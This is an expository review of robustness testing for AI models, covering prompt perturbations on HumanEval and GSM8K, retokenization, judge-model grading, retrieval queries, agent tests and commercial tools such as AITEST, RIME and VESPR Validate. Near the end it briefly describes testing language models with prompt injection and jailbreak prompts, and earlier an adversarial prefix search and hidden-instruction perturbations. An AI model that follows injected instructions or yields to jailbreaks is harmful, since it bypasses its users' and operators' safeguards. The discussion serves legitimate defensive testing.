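On HumanEval, word-level changes reduced the share of working programs from 37.20% to 0.92% for Qwen3-32B and from 47.56% to 1.83% for Llama 3.3-70B. The models had copied the noise into their code, writing lines such as "return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)", which a person can still read but which won't run because of the misplaced spaces. The prompts also contain the first lines of the program, so a change there may leave the model with no way to produce working code. The drop is therefore weak evidence about how well the models understood the tasks.

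Results on GSM8K were less uniform. Padding cut Qwen3-32B's score from 65.05% to 20.47% but barely affected Llama 3.3-70B. Llama scored higher than usual when the prompt contained a persona or similar addition (65.58% compared with 53.75%).

### Changes in the ranking

People often use benchmarks to choose between models, so a change in the models' ranking can matter more than a drop that affects them all equally. A single perturbation changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, cites this as a reversal between two models in 63% of cases, which is a much stronger claim, because the ranking of six models changes whenever any two of them swap places.

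The size of the change is clearer from Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's old and new rank. Identical rankings give 1. If two neighbours among six models trade places, the correlation is 1 − 12/210, or 0.94.

Without solved examples, the average correlation was 0.91 when the program added spaces around punctuation, not much lower than one such swap would produce. It was 0.67 for quotation marks and 0.63 for line breaks, so the order of the models changed substantially. With solved examples, most correlations were above 0.9. Someone choosing between two models with similar scores should test both on several wordings, but a model with a large lead will usually stay ahead when prompts contain a few typos.

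### One run per wording

Romanou and colleagues ran each wording once, so they can't separate the effect of the wording from the randomness of commercial models, which can give different answers to an identical prompt. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of getting a question right, whatever the wording. Its results over many wordings will have a variance of about 0.16, and the formula counts all of it as an effect of wording. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge this and call their wording variance an upper bound.

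Ten of the fifteen changes to the prompts, from extra spaces around punctuation to a complete rewrite, lowered GPT-5's score by 3.5 to 5.7 points. It would be odd for such different changes to lower the score by almost the same amount. A possible explanation is that the run on unaltered questions went unusually well or differed in some other way. Repeating that run a few times would show how much scores vary when the wording stays the same.

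Paraphrasing the questions lowered most models' performance little or not at all, and two of the Llama models improved. The models may handle paraphrases well, but Romanou and colleagues point out that GPT-4o may also have made the questions easier by standardising the language. People rephrase questions less tidily, so a fairer test would use rewrites by people, including those who write in a second language.

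Romanou and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 lost only slightly less accuracy on altered prompts when it wrote out a chain of thought, a step-by-step solution, before answering. They tested three word-level changes that had been particularly damaging: typos, dropped stop words and extra spaces. These changes lowered accuracy by 2.79 points without a chain of thought (from 92.00% to 89.21%) and by 2.38 points with one (from 93.02% to 90.64%).

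The difference of 0.41 points is statistically significant but small, and it is smaller still in relative terms. The chain of thought made the model more accurate, but damaged text raised the error rate by about a third both without it (from 8.00% to 10.79%) and with it (from 6.98% to 9.36%). These results aren't comparable with those in the main table, partly because this experiment excluded questions for which the program couldn't extract an answer.

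GPT-5 also scored the written reasoning from 0 to 100. The changes lowered the score by about two points, and correct answers tended to come with higher-scoring reasoning. Romanou and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps mainly when the perturbation hasn't damaged the reasoning. This is plausible, but GPT-5's grading prompt included the correct answer and an instruction to ignore whether the model had reached it. If GPT-5 didn't fully follow that instruction, the scores partly measure correctness.

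Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced both commercial models. The GPT-5 results cover only its minimal-reasoning setting, and asking Claude Opus 4.5 for a chain of thought differs from using a model trained to reason at length. The exact drops are therefore a poor guide to newer systems. The method is easier to reuse, though testing fifteen changes plus the original wording takes sixteen times as many model calls as an ordinary benchmark.

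### A shared catalogue of changes

Two studies that report results for "typos" can mean quite different things by the word. IBM's perturber, a free program that Tran released in October 2026, is an attempt to fix this. It has 68 changes in 11 families, each with a name and a definition, and makes one change at a time. For changes that don't require a language model, the same text, settings and seed (the number that fixes the random choices) always give the same result.

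A tester combines changes by running one on the output of another, so the order matters. Capitalising each word of "hello world" and then merging the words gives "HelloWorld", while merging first gives "Helloworld". A study therefore has to report the order of the changes as well as their names, settings and seed.

The catalogue includes changes that Brittlebench lacks, such as swapping "its" and "it's", replacing letters with lookalikes from another alphabet and inserting invisible characters. It also contains hidden instructions, which change the prompt's meaning by adding to the task. Tran marks these as out of scope for robustness tests but keeps them for security testing.

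Tran used Llama-3.3-70B to judge how often each family of changes preserved meaning. Padding and formatting changes scored 1.00, but word-level changes scored only 0.74. This is far below Brittlebench's 99.8%, though Romanou and colleagues checked only four word-level changes and asked whether the answer stayed the same, which is a more lenient test than whether two texts mean the same. Tran's rates come from only six input texts, so they are a check that the software works, not a reliable measurement for each family.

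The judge made at least one apparent mistake. It accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France". A question that starts that way is unlikely to have the same answer.

Tran also gives an example of why average accuracy isn't enough. On ARC questions, swapping easily confused words had almost no net effect on any model's accuracy, but it changed around fifty of each model's answers, with about as many going from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Reporting the number of changes in each direction takes no extra work and would have revealed the instability immediately.

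### The same text in different tokens

A language model processes text as tokens, so a small edit can change its input more than a reader would expect. For example, a typo may split a familiar word into several rare tokens. A tester can measure the effect of tokenization alone by keeping the text fixed and changing only how the tokenizer splits it.

Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, tested several open models by changing how a text is divided into tokens. A program normally divides a text in one standard way, but the model's vocabulary allows others. For example, the single token "probable" can become "prob" and "able". Every character stays the same, so the correct answer can't change. This is the closest text equivalent of changing an image's pixels too slightly for anyone to see. The test requires direct access to the model's token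 input, which an ordinary chat window doesn't give.

Jain and colleagues tracked OLMo-2-7B, an open model with published training checkpoints, through its training. At each stage, they measured how far an unusual division of the text moved the model's internal representation of the prompt from its usual position. This shift shrank during training in every sampled layer except the last. The model gradually learned to treat the different pieces as the same text, although its training data contained only the standard divisions. The shift grew in the last layer, but this may partly reflect scale, because that layer's values are a rescaled version of the previous layer's.

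The remaining differences still affect answers. For each problem, the researchers tried several divisions and counted the problem as solved if at least one led to a correct answer. The model solved more problems with more attempts, including some programming tasks that it hadn't solved with the standard division. A wrong answer to one version of a prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model can't solve the problem.

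*How Perturbations Propagate* shows how a single measure can mislead. It reports tests of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on texts with randomly replaced characters. The tests recorded negative log-likelihood, which is higher when a text is less predictable to the model. This rose from 3.92 on clean text to 7.21 with 30% of the characters replaced, then fell to 6.73 with 50% replaced. Although the fall looks like an improvement, the text that GPT-2 then wrote had moved even further from its usual output, from 0.88 to 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1.

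The study also compared random token replacements with replacements that a gradient search chose for the same positions. The replacements from the search damaged the output of all six models more than the random ones did. All six models are small, so the effect sizes may not apply to large models.

### Judging open-ended answers

A program can grade a multiple-choice answer by comparing its letter with the correct one. When a model answers in its own words, the program can use three other methods, each prone to different errors: searching the text for a known answer, asking another model to judge it, or comparing the answers to two wordings of the prompt.

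Searching a response for a known answer takes little computation and gives the same result every time. However, it rejects correct answers that are worded differently and can accept wrong ones. For example, if the question is when a festival takes place and the recorded answer is "May", a program that ignores capitals would accept "it may vary from year to year". This method works best for names, dates and numbers, and worst for explanations or advice.

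A judge model can identify a correct answer in unfamiliar words, so it suits a much wider range of tasks. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) had one model write ten variants of each of 12,000 instructions. A second model responded to all 132,000 prompts, originals and variants alike. A third model, the judge, scored each response from 1 to 100, with 30% of the score for accuracy, 25% for relevance, 20% for completeness, 15% for clarity and 10% for practical value.

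They found that instructions with higher average scores had more consistent scores across the eleven wordings, which they call a scaling law. The link may be less informative than that name suggests, because one failed response both lowers the average and increases the spread. If ten responses score 90 and one scores 20, the average falls from 90 to 83.6 and the standard deviation rises from 0 to about 20. A model that occasionally failed at random would therefore show a similar pattern.

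Xie and colleagues also treat all ten variants as equivalent to the original, but some variants loosen the instruction with words such as "roughly", so a looser response to them isn't a failure. Some of the spread may also come from the judge, which may score the same response differently on another day. Scoring a few hundred responses twice would show how much. A tester should also have people check a sample of the judge's decisions, especially those where the two wordings got different scores.

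Comparing answers with each other is an invariance test, so it misses consistent errors and raises false alarms when a question has several correct answers. Long responses are also difficult to compare. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* that two responses can be almost identical overall and still differ in a crucial name, number or conclusion. For example, two summaries of a prescription could match in nearly every word, but one could say "5 mg twice a day" and the other "50 mg twice a day".

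Li and colleagues compare two responses piece by piece. Their program splits both at punctuation marks, matches each piece of one with the most similar pieces of the other, and concentrates on the pieces that changed most. They use this method to train summarising models and report better robustness to typos, deletions, synonyms and paraphrases. It could also serve as a test, but it relies on the model's internal representations, which suppliers of commercial models don't usually provide. Those representations may also be similar for 5 and 50, so the test could miss a change from one to the other. A simple program could catch this error without any access to the model by extracting all names and numbers from both responses and listing the differences.

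### Questions to a retrieval system

Many companies connect a language model to a search program, called a retriever, which finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. A typo can then cause an error by making the retriever find the wrong documents or by making the model misread the question, and the final answer doesn't show which happened.

Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, tested the parts of such systems separately. They combined four retrievers with three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and used questions from three collections, one of them biomedical. They made five versions of each question for every type of change: typos in 10% or 25% of the words, a more formal tone, redundant text, and ambiguity. GPT-4o wrote all the versions except those with typos.

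Perçin and colleagues scored the retriever with Recall@5, the share of the relevant documents that appear among its first five results. They scored the language models with a program that checked whether each response contained the known answer. They avoided a judge model because the results would have depended on which judge they used. They tested each language model without any documents, with only the correct documents, and with the documents the retriever found.

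Typos made the language models perform much worse when they had to answer from memory. Performance mostly recovered when the models received the correct documents, especially when only 10% of the words had typos. An ordinary benchmark, where the model works from memory, may therefore underestimate the robustness of a system with a good retriever.

BM25, an older retriever that matches words, handled typos better than the two retrievers that compare meanings numerically, but those two handled redundant text better. A formal tone had the least effect on both kinds.

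To find the source of a failure, Perçin and colleagues calculated how closely changes in the final answers followed changes in each part of a system. For one system answering general questions, the correlation was 0.27 to 0.40 for the retriever, depending on the type of change, and at most 0.16 for the language model. A company with results like these should work on its retriever first.

In the biomedical questions, typos again affected the final answers mainly through the retriever. But with redundant text, the final answers correlated much more with the language model (0.35) than with the retriever (0.05). All of these correlations are modest, so they are more useful for deciding where to look than for explaining individual failures.

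Two of the changes, adding redundancy and adding ambiguity, also affect the question itself. The redundant version of "when does the cannes film festival take place" mentions that Cannes is a city in France and that the festival attracts filmmakers, which gives the retriever extra words to search for. Replacing "rapper" with "artist" makes a question more ambiguous, so several answers may be correct. A drop in the score is then partly due to the test.

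### Agents that act

An agent is a language model that takes actions, such as searching a database or issuing a refund. Comparing its actions under two wordings of the same request would raise many false alarms, because an agent can do the job properly whether it looks up an order before or after checking the refund policy.

It usually makes more sense to check the result. If a customer asks for a refund of 40 dollars, the database should then show one refund of 40 dollars to that customer, whether or not the request contained typos. A program can check this exactly, however the agent phrased its reply. But the refund could be correct even if the agent had also opened another customer's file, so the test also needs a list of actions the agent must never take, like the unsafe actions in Pai and Xian's tests of bank agents.

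Errors can also build up over a long task, because an agent often bases each step on the result of the previous one. A typo in the first message that makes the agent search for the wrong order can make every later step wrong, though the agent may recover if it detects that the name doesn't match and searches again. Other failures begin later, for instance with a misspelled name in a database or an untidy web page. To find those, the testing program has to alter what the agent's tools return as well as the first message.

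Agents often have to write their output in a fixed format with named fields, which a developer describes in a schema. Perturber can reorder a schema's fields without changing which outputs the schema allows. The order can still affect the result, because some systems make the model write the fields in the order listed. If "answer" comes before "reasoning", the model has to answer before working through the problem.

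## Tools that test several kinds of data

A bank may use one model to score loans, another to read photographed documents and a third to answer customers' questions, and its testers would rather learn one program than three. Pysmennyi and colleagues list common perturbations for images, including blurring, rotation and changes of light, and for text, including typos, synonyms and added unrelated text. The two lists share no entries, but the check is the same for both kinds of data, because a metamorphic relation has to hold between the outputs for the original and perturbed inputs. A general tool could therefore use the same check for both and switch only the perturbation generator. IBM's AITEST, Robust Intelligence's RIME and CalypsoAI's VESPR Validate show how far this works in practice.

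### One flow for every model

*Testing Framework for Black-box AI Models* (Aggarwal, Shaikh and colleagues, 2021) presented AITEST as a tool for tables, text and time series. Eight months later, *Automated Testing of AI Models* (Haldar, Vijaykeerthy and Saha, 2021) added images and speech. IBM's clients may explain why images came late, since Haldar and colleagues note that finance companies mostly use models built on tables.

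The steps are the same for every type of model:

1. The tester registers the model by entering the address of its interface, the login details and a template for requests. A pattern shows AITEST where to find the predicted label and its confidence in the response.
2. The tester uploads seed data, such as the training data, from which AITEST creates test inputs.
3. The tester chooses properties to check, such as sensitivity to typos, and sets the thresholds.
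4. AITEST generates the test cases, sends them to the model and marks each as passed or failed.
5. It reports the scores and shows the failed examples with a short explanation. The tester can then compare several runs.

All of AITEST's tests are black-box, so they work on gradient-boosted trees as easily as on a neural network.

Sharing these steps required a loose definition of a test case. Aggarwal and colleagues define it as a set of inputs with whatever reference values the check needs, whereas a case in ordinary software testing is one input with one expected output. A test of accuracy needs one record and its label. A test of individual fairness needs two records that differ only in a trait such as gender. A test of group fairness needs a set of records, in which AITEST compares how often two groups get the favourable outcome. By default, the ratio must lie between 0.8 and 1.25, so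 a lender that approves 30% of women and 40% of men would fail with a ratio of 0.75. An image and its blurred copy also fit this definition, and Haldar and colleagues write that adding images and speech required little change to the framework.

### What IBM wrote anew for each data type

| Data type | How AITEST makes test inputs | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Tables | Generates rows that resemble the training data | A wrong label, different labels for a matched pair, or unequal treatment of groups |
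| Text | Adds typos or noise, changes adjectives, tense or voice, or paraphrases | The label changes |
| Time series | Adds a constant or shuffles the records | The forecast error rises too much or too little |
| Images | Applies one of eleven fixed transformations or runs a search | The class changes |
| Speech | Adds noise or changes the speaker's accent or gender | The transcript contains wrong words |

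For tables, AITEST trains a decision tree to imitate the model and generates equal numbers of rows for each path through the tree. Sharma and Wehrheim's loan tree, for example, has four paths. If 90 of 100 real applicants follow the same path, a random sample hardly tests the other three, whereas AITEST would generate 25 applicants for each. Aggarwal and colleagues report that their generated rows covered 50% more paths than random data and revealed robustness failures on about 45% more paths than the ordinary test data.

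These figures depend on how well the tree imitates the model. On three public datasets, Haldar and colleagues' imitation trees agreed with the models on 91.12% to 97.92% of the test records, so a tree may have no separate path for some regions where the model behaves differently. The rows also copy the statistical pattern of the training data, which keeps instalments roughly in line with loan amounts but doesn't by itself make each instalment match the formula. Constrained attacks on credit models avoid this weakness.

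AITEST paraphrases a text by translating it into 20 languages and back into English. It then keeps only the versions that preserve the original nouns and verbs or replace them with synonyms. This removes some nonsense, but the filter doesn't check words like "hardly" and "not", which are neither nouns nor verbs. A paraphrase that turned "hardly memorable" into "just memorable" could pass, and if the model correctly changed its label in response, AITEST would count that as a failure.

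The time series tests need no labels for future events, but two of their relations are open to question. One test adds a tiny constant to every value and requires the forecast error to stay nearly the same. The constant is a hundredth of the average change from one value to the next. If increases and decreases cancel in that average, the constant is close to zero, and the model passes on nearly unchanged data.

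Another test adds ten times the range of the training data to every value and requires the model's error to rise sharply. Aggarwal and colleagues reason that a small rise would mean the model rescales its inputs, which they consider incorrect. If daily sales in the training data run from 100 to 150, the test adds 500 to every day's figure. A model that forecasts tomorrow's sales as today's plus the usual change would be just as accurate as before. It would fail the test, although its method is sensible for sales that can move to a new level.

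For speech, the tester sets the loudness of white noise as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels:

SNR = 20 · log₁₀(RMS of the speech / RMS of the noise)

Root mean square (RMS) measures average strength, so at 20 dB the noise is a tenth as strong as the speech. The score is the word error rate, the number of omitted, replaced or inserted words divided by the number of words in the original. When Haldar and colleagues added wind noise to "I need a minute", the transcript read "I need a man", a rate of 0.25. A French accent turned "repeat please" into "he Peter please", a rate of 1.0. A voice assistant would probably misunderstand both requests, so the lower rate doesn't mean a milder failure.

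AITEST creates a new accent by generating the whole sentence with a speech synthesiser. If the original is a recording of a person, the test changes the voice and the sound quality as well as the accent. Comparing two synthetic voices would isolate the accent better.

### Fixed transformations and a search

Haldar and colleagues tested the image functions on a CIFAR-10 classifier that labelled 92.1% of unaltered pictures correctly. Its accuracy under the eleven fixed transformations averaged 87.7%, ranging from 82.1% (zooming in and blurring) to 91.0% (rotation). A search for the worst case reduced it to 9%, slightly below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. A model for handwritten digits scored 91.0% to 97.8% under the fixed transformations and 10% under the search.

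The search uses Bayesian optimisation, a black-box method. The program adds a pattern of noise to the picture, records the model's response and predicts how the model would respond to untried patterns. It also estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It then tries a pattern whose predicted response is promising or very uncertain, updates its predictions and repeats.

The gap suggests that a classifier can handle fog and blur well and still be easy to fool deliberately. But Haldar and colleagues don't state the perturbation budget or the number of attempts. With a large enough budget, the search could make the picture unrecognisable, so readers can't compare the 9% with RobustBench scores or with another run of AITEST.

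The fixed transformations could also provide an intermediate score, the share of pictures that the model classifies correctly under all eleven, without additional model calls. The published averages place this share between 43.8% and 82.1%, assuming that no transformation corrects an existing error. The low figure applies if each transformation causes new errors on different pictures, and the high figure if the errors all fall on the same pictures.

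### RIME and the unseen category

The main source on how RIME works is documentation from its maker, Robust Intelligence. The company's *RIME model testing* describes separate groups of tests for tables, language and images. A customer supplies a reference set of clean training data, an evaluation set that resembles the data the model will receive in use, and a function that returns the model's predictions.

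Robust Intelligence's *RIME overview* lists some tests that apply to all three kinds of data, including average confidence, accuracy over several classes and changes in the mix of labels between the two datasets. None of these requires altering the input. It also lists 17 transformations and 5 attacks that apply only to tables. In RIME, as in AITEST, the scoring was easier to share across data types than the perturbations were.

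The unseen-category test is typical of the tabular group. Robust Intelligence's *Text Classification Tests* gives the example of a column called "Animal" that contains only "Cat" and "Dog" in the reference set. If "Mouse" appears in the evaluation set, RIME flags the row. It then compares the model's performance on rows with and without unseen values, or the model's predictions if there are no labels.

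Robust Intelligence's *AI Stress Tests* shows the result for a column of customers' operating systems. RIME found seven unseen values, including "Windows", "Mac OS X 10.9" and "Mac OS X 10_11_4", in nine rows and reported a low-severity failure. Another test on the same page used 10,000 rows, so the nine rows were probably about 0.09% of the data. The output contains no figure for the effect on the model, possibly because the settings require at least ten samples to measure it.

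This result is weak evidence about the model. Some of the unseen values may be familiar systems in a different format, since some version numbers have dots and others have underscores. If so, cleaning up the column would fix the problem without retraining. The test also doesn't perturb any records and only counts what the evaluation set already contains.

A related RIME test perturbs records by putting unseen categories into clean rows, then measures the effect on the model. Robust Intelligence's *Test Categories* lists tests of this kind under "Transformations" and those that leave records unchanged under "Abnormal Inputs". A customer who wants to know how a new operating system would affect the model's decisions needs a Transformations test.

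Many of RIME's other tabular tests also concern data quality. They look for duplicate rows, store the number 2.3 as text, delete required characters from a value, or replace a missing value with an empty string. Robust Intelligence cites research on data quality as background for its abnormal-input tests. Another vendor, Openlayer, calls the same unseen-category test *New category count* and lists it under "Consistency".

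Tables need these checks more than images do because the meaning of a column depends on the software that fills it. A camera produces the same kind of array every day, but a programmer elsewhere in the company can rename a category in a table without telling the team that runs the model. Customers see the resulting errors as model failures, so it is reasonable to test for them, but passing many data checks is not evidence that the model itself is robust.

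One of these tests comes close to learning a domain constraint by looking for pairs of categories that almost never occur together. If half of all customer records list the United States and a fifth list Central European Time, the two would occur together in 10% of rows by chance. RIME flags the combination if it occurs in less than 2% of that number, or 0.2% of rows. The rule would catch a faulty import, but it would also flag an American customer who lives in Berlin. The test compares only categories, so it couldn't find the formula for a loan instalment.

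### Passes that prove little

The model in these examples appears to be a payment fraud detector. Robust Intelligence's *Adversarial Attacks* describes attacking a model for the IEEE-CIS payments, and the column names match that dataset. One test in the documentation searches for changes to a single column that move the model's score. These changes moved the score by an average of 0.0056, below the warning level of 0.05, so the model passed. But the test used only ten rows. If such changes worked on 5% of payments, a random sample of ten would include none of those payments about 60% of the time.

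A second example compares accuracy across device types. The documentation doesn't state how many frauds the model caught, but readers can calculate the numbers from the published counts and accuracies.

| Device type | Payments | Frauds | Frauds caught | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop | 1,504 | 100 | 26 | 94.6% |
| Mobile | 947 | 107 | 45 | 92.9% |
| None recorded | 7,549 | 163 | 3 | 97.9% |

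RIME compared the model's accuracy across device types, reported a pass, and named mobile devices as the worst group. However, the model caught 42% of the frauds on mobile devices and fewer than 2% where no device type was recorded. Differences like this often don't show up in accuracy when fraud is rare. The fault lies in the choice of measure rather than in RIME, which can also compare recall across groups and would have revealed the problem that way. That choice is easy to overlook when an automated tool gives the result as the single word "PASS".

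RIME's language tests are closer to the usual idea of a stress test. Several of them misspell 30% of the words in a text, for example by swapping letters or imitating the errors of a document scanner. These corruptions are random, although the documentation calls them attacks. Other tests insert invisible characters or lookalike letters, as IBM's perturber also does. One test instead searches for a meaningless opening, such as "the why y could", that pushes the model's predictions for a whole batch of texts towards a chosen class.

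Robust Intelligence also claims that its full test suite "fulfills" the risk management requirement of the EU's AI Act, which was still a proposal at the time. The company says this requirement includes identifying foreseeable risks throughout a system's life and taking measures against them. Test results can support that work, but somebody still has to decide which risks matter and what to do about a failure.

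### VESPR Validate and the baggage scanner

VESPR Validate covers a narrower range of data. Carahsoft's *CalypsoAI Solutions for the Public Sector*, a reseller's page, advertises more than 15 tests, including ones for bad weather, moving subjects, poor image quality and compression. ImageNet-C contains similar corruptions. A video version simulates weather using physics, which might produce more realistic fog than random cloud patterns do, but the page gives no measurements. The software also generates a report recording how the model performed and why someone approved it.

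In a statement on the website of IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, CalypsoAI also lists white-box and black-box attacks, and tests of whether a model leaks its training data. It says it has experience with satellite pictures, X-rays, infrared, radar, video and language models. All of these except language models involve imagery, so the same perturbations can be used to test many of them. The company claims gains of 60 to 80 times over manual testing, but doesn't explain what it measured.

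According to VentureBeat, the US Department of Homeland Security used VESPR Validate in a programme to speed up baggage screening at airports. The article gives no test results, so it does not show whether the product found anything.

A ready-made list of tests also has limits for a baggage scanner. Fog doesn't matter inside an X-ray machine, but clutter, overlapping objects and the angle of the bag probably do. A smuggler can choose how to pack but can't edit the scanner's pixels, so a realistic worst-case test would search over arrangements of objects, just as a realistic fraud test changes only the columns that a fraudster controls.

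### From model testing to language model security

Larger companies have since bought both vendors. In *Fortifying the future of security for AI* (2024), Cisco announced on 24 September that it had completed its purchase of Robust Intelligence, although another Cisco page gives the date as October. Cisco now describes the firm as the core of its AI Defense and Foundation AI offerings and credits it with pioneering work on algorithmic red teaming, in which a program searches for ways to make an AI system misbehave. It is unclear whether customers can still buy RIME's tabular tests.

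CalypsoAI's shift towards language models is easier to trace. In its statement to IARPA, the company was already promoting Moderator, which scans users' prompts to a language model and the model's responses. In September 2025, the network software company F5 agreed to buy CalypsoAI for $180 million, more than four times the funding it had raised, according to SiliconANGLE's *F5 acquires AI security provider CalypsoAI for $180M* (2025). F5 completed the purchase that month and introduced two products, AI Guardrails and AI Red Team (F5, 2025).

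RegTech Analyst's *F5 acquires CalypsoAI to boost enterprise AI security* reports that by then, CalypsoAI's tools were testing language models with more than 10,000 attack prompts a month, a figure that presumably comes from the vendor. The attacks include prompt injection, which hides instructions in the input, and jailbreaks, which try to get around a model's restrictions. These tests use a different pass criterion from tests that reword a benchmark question. A typo should not change the answer, but a jailbreak should get a refusal even if the model would have answered an innocent version of the request.

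### Whether the tools predict failures

The published material on these three products includes no independent evidence that their results predict failures in use, though such evidence may exist elsewhere. Aggarwal and colleagues report that AITEST's text tests found problems in all six client models they examined, and that retraining on the failed cases improved accuracy and robustness. They withheld the details because of client confidentiality. Finding problems in every model is also weak evidence without a count of false alarms, because a test with a faulty oracle would also report problems in every model.

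The evidence is probably weakest for tables. The AI Verify Foundation, which publishes open-source testing software, designed its robustness tool mainly for images. Its *Robustness Toolbox* warns that results for tables need caution because this use is "not well-tested". The tool uses the boundary attack, which usually starts from an input that the model gets wrong and gradually moves it towards the original while keeping the prediction wrong. With images, every intermediate input is a valid image, but with tables, the intermediate inputs can contain fractional categories.

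A convincing study would record stress test results for many models before deployment, then check whether those results predicted later failures better than ordinary accuracy did. RichardWebster and Veenhuis point out that field data is expensive to collect for every condition that matters, which may be one reason such studies are hard to find.

Insurers might eventually be able to measure how well stress tests predict losses by comparing customers' test reports with their later claims. CalypsoAI's chief executive told VentureBeat that insurance companies wanted to insure AI models and needed to understand how the models performed in realistic conditions, but he named no insurer. A stress test would give an insurer only part of the information it needs to set a price. If fog raises a detector's error rate from 2% to 12% and affects 5% of its images, the average error rate rises by half a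 percentage point, but the insurer still has to estimate what each error costs. For deliberate attacks, it would also have to estimate how often people attempt them.
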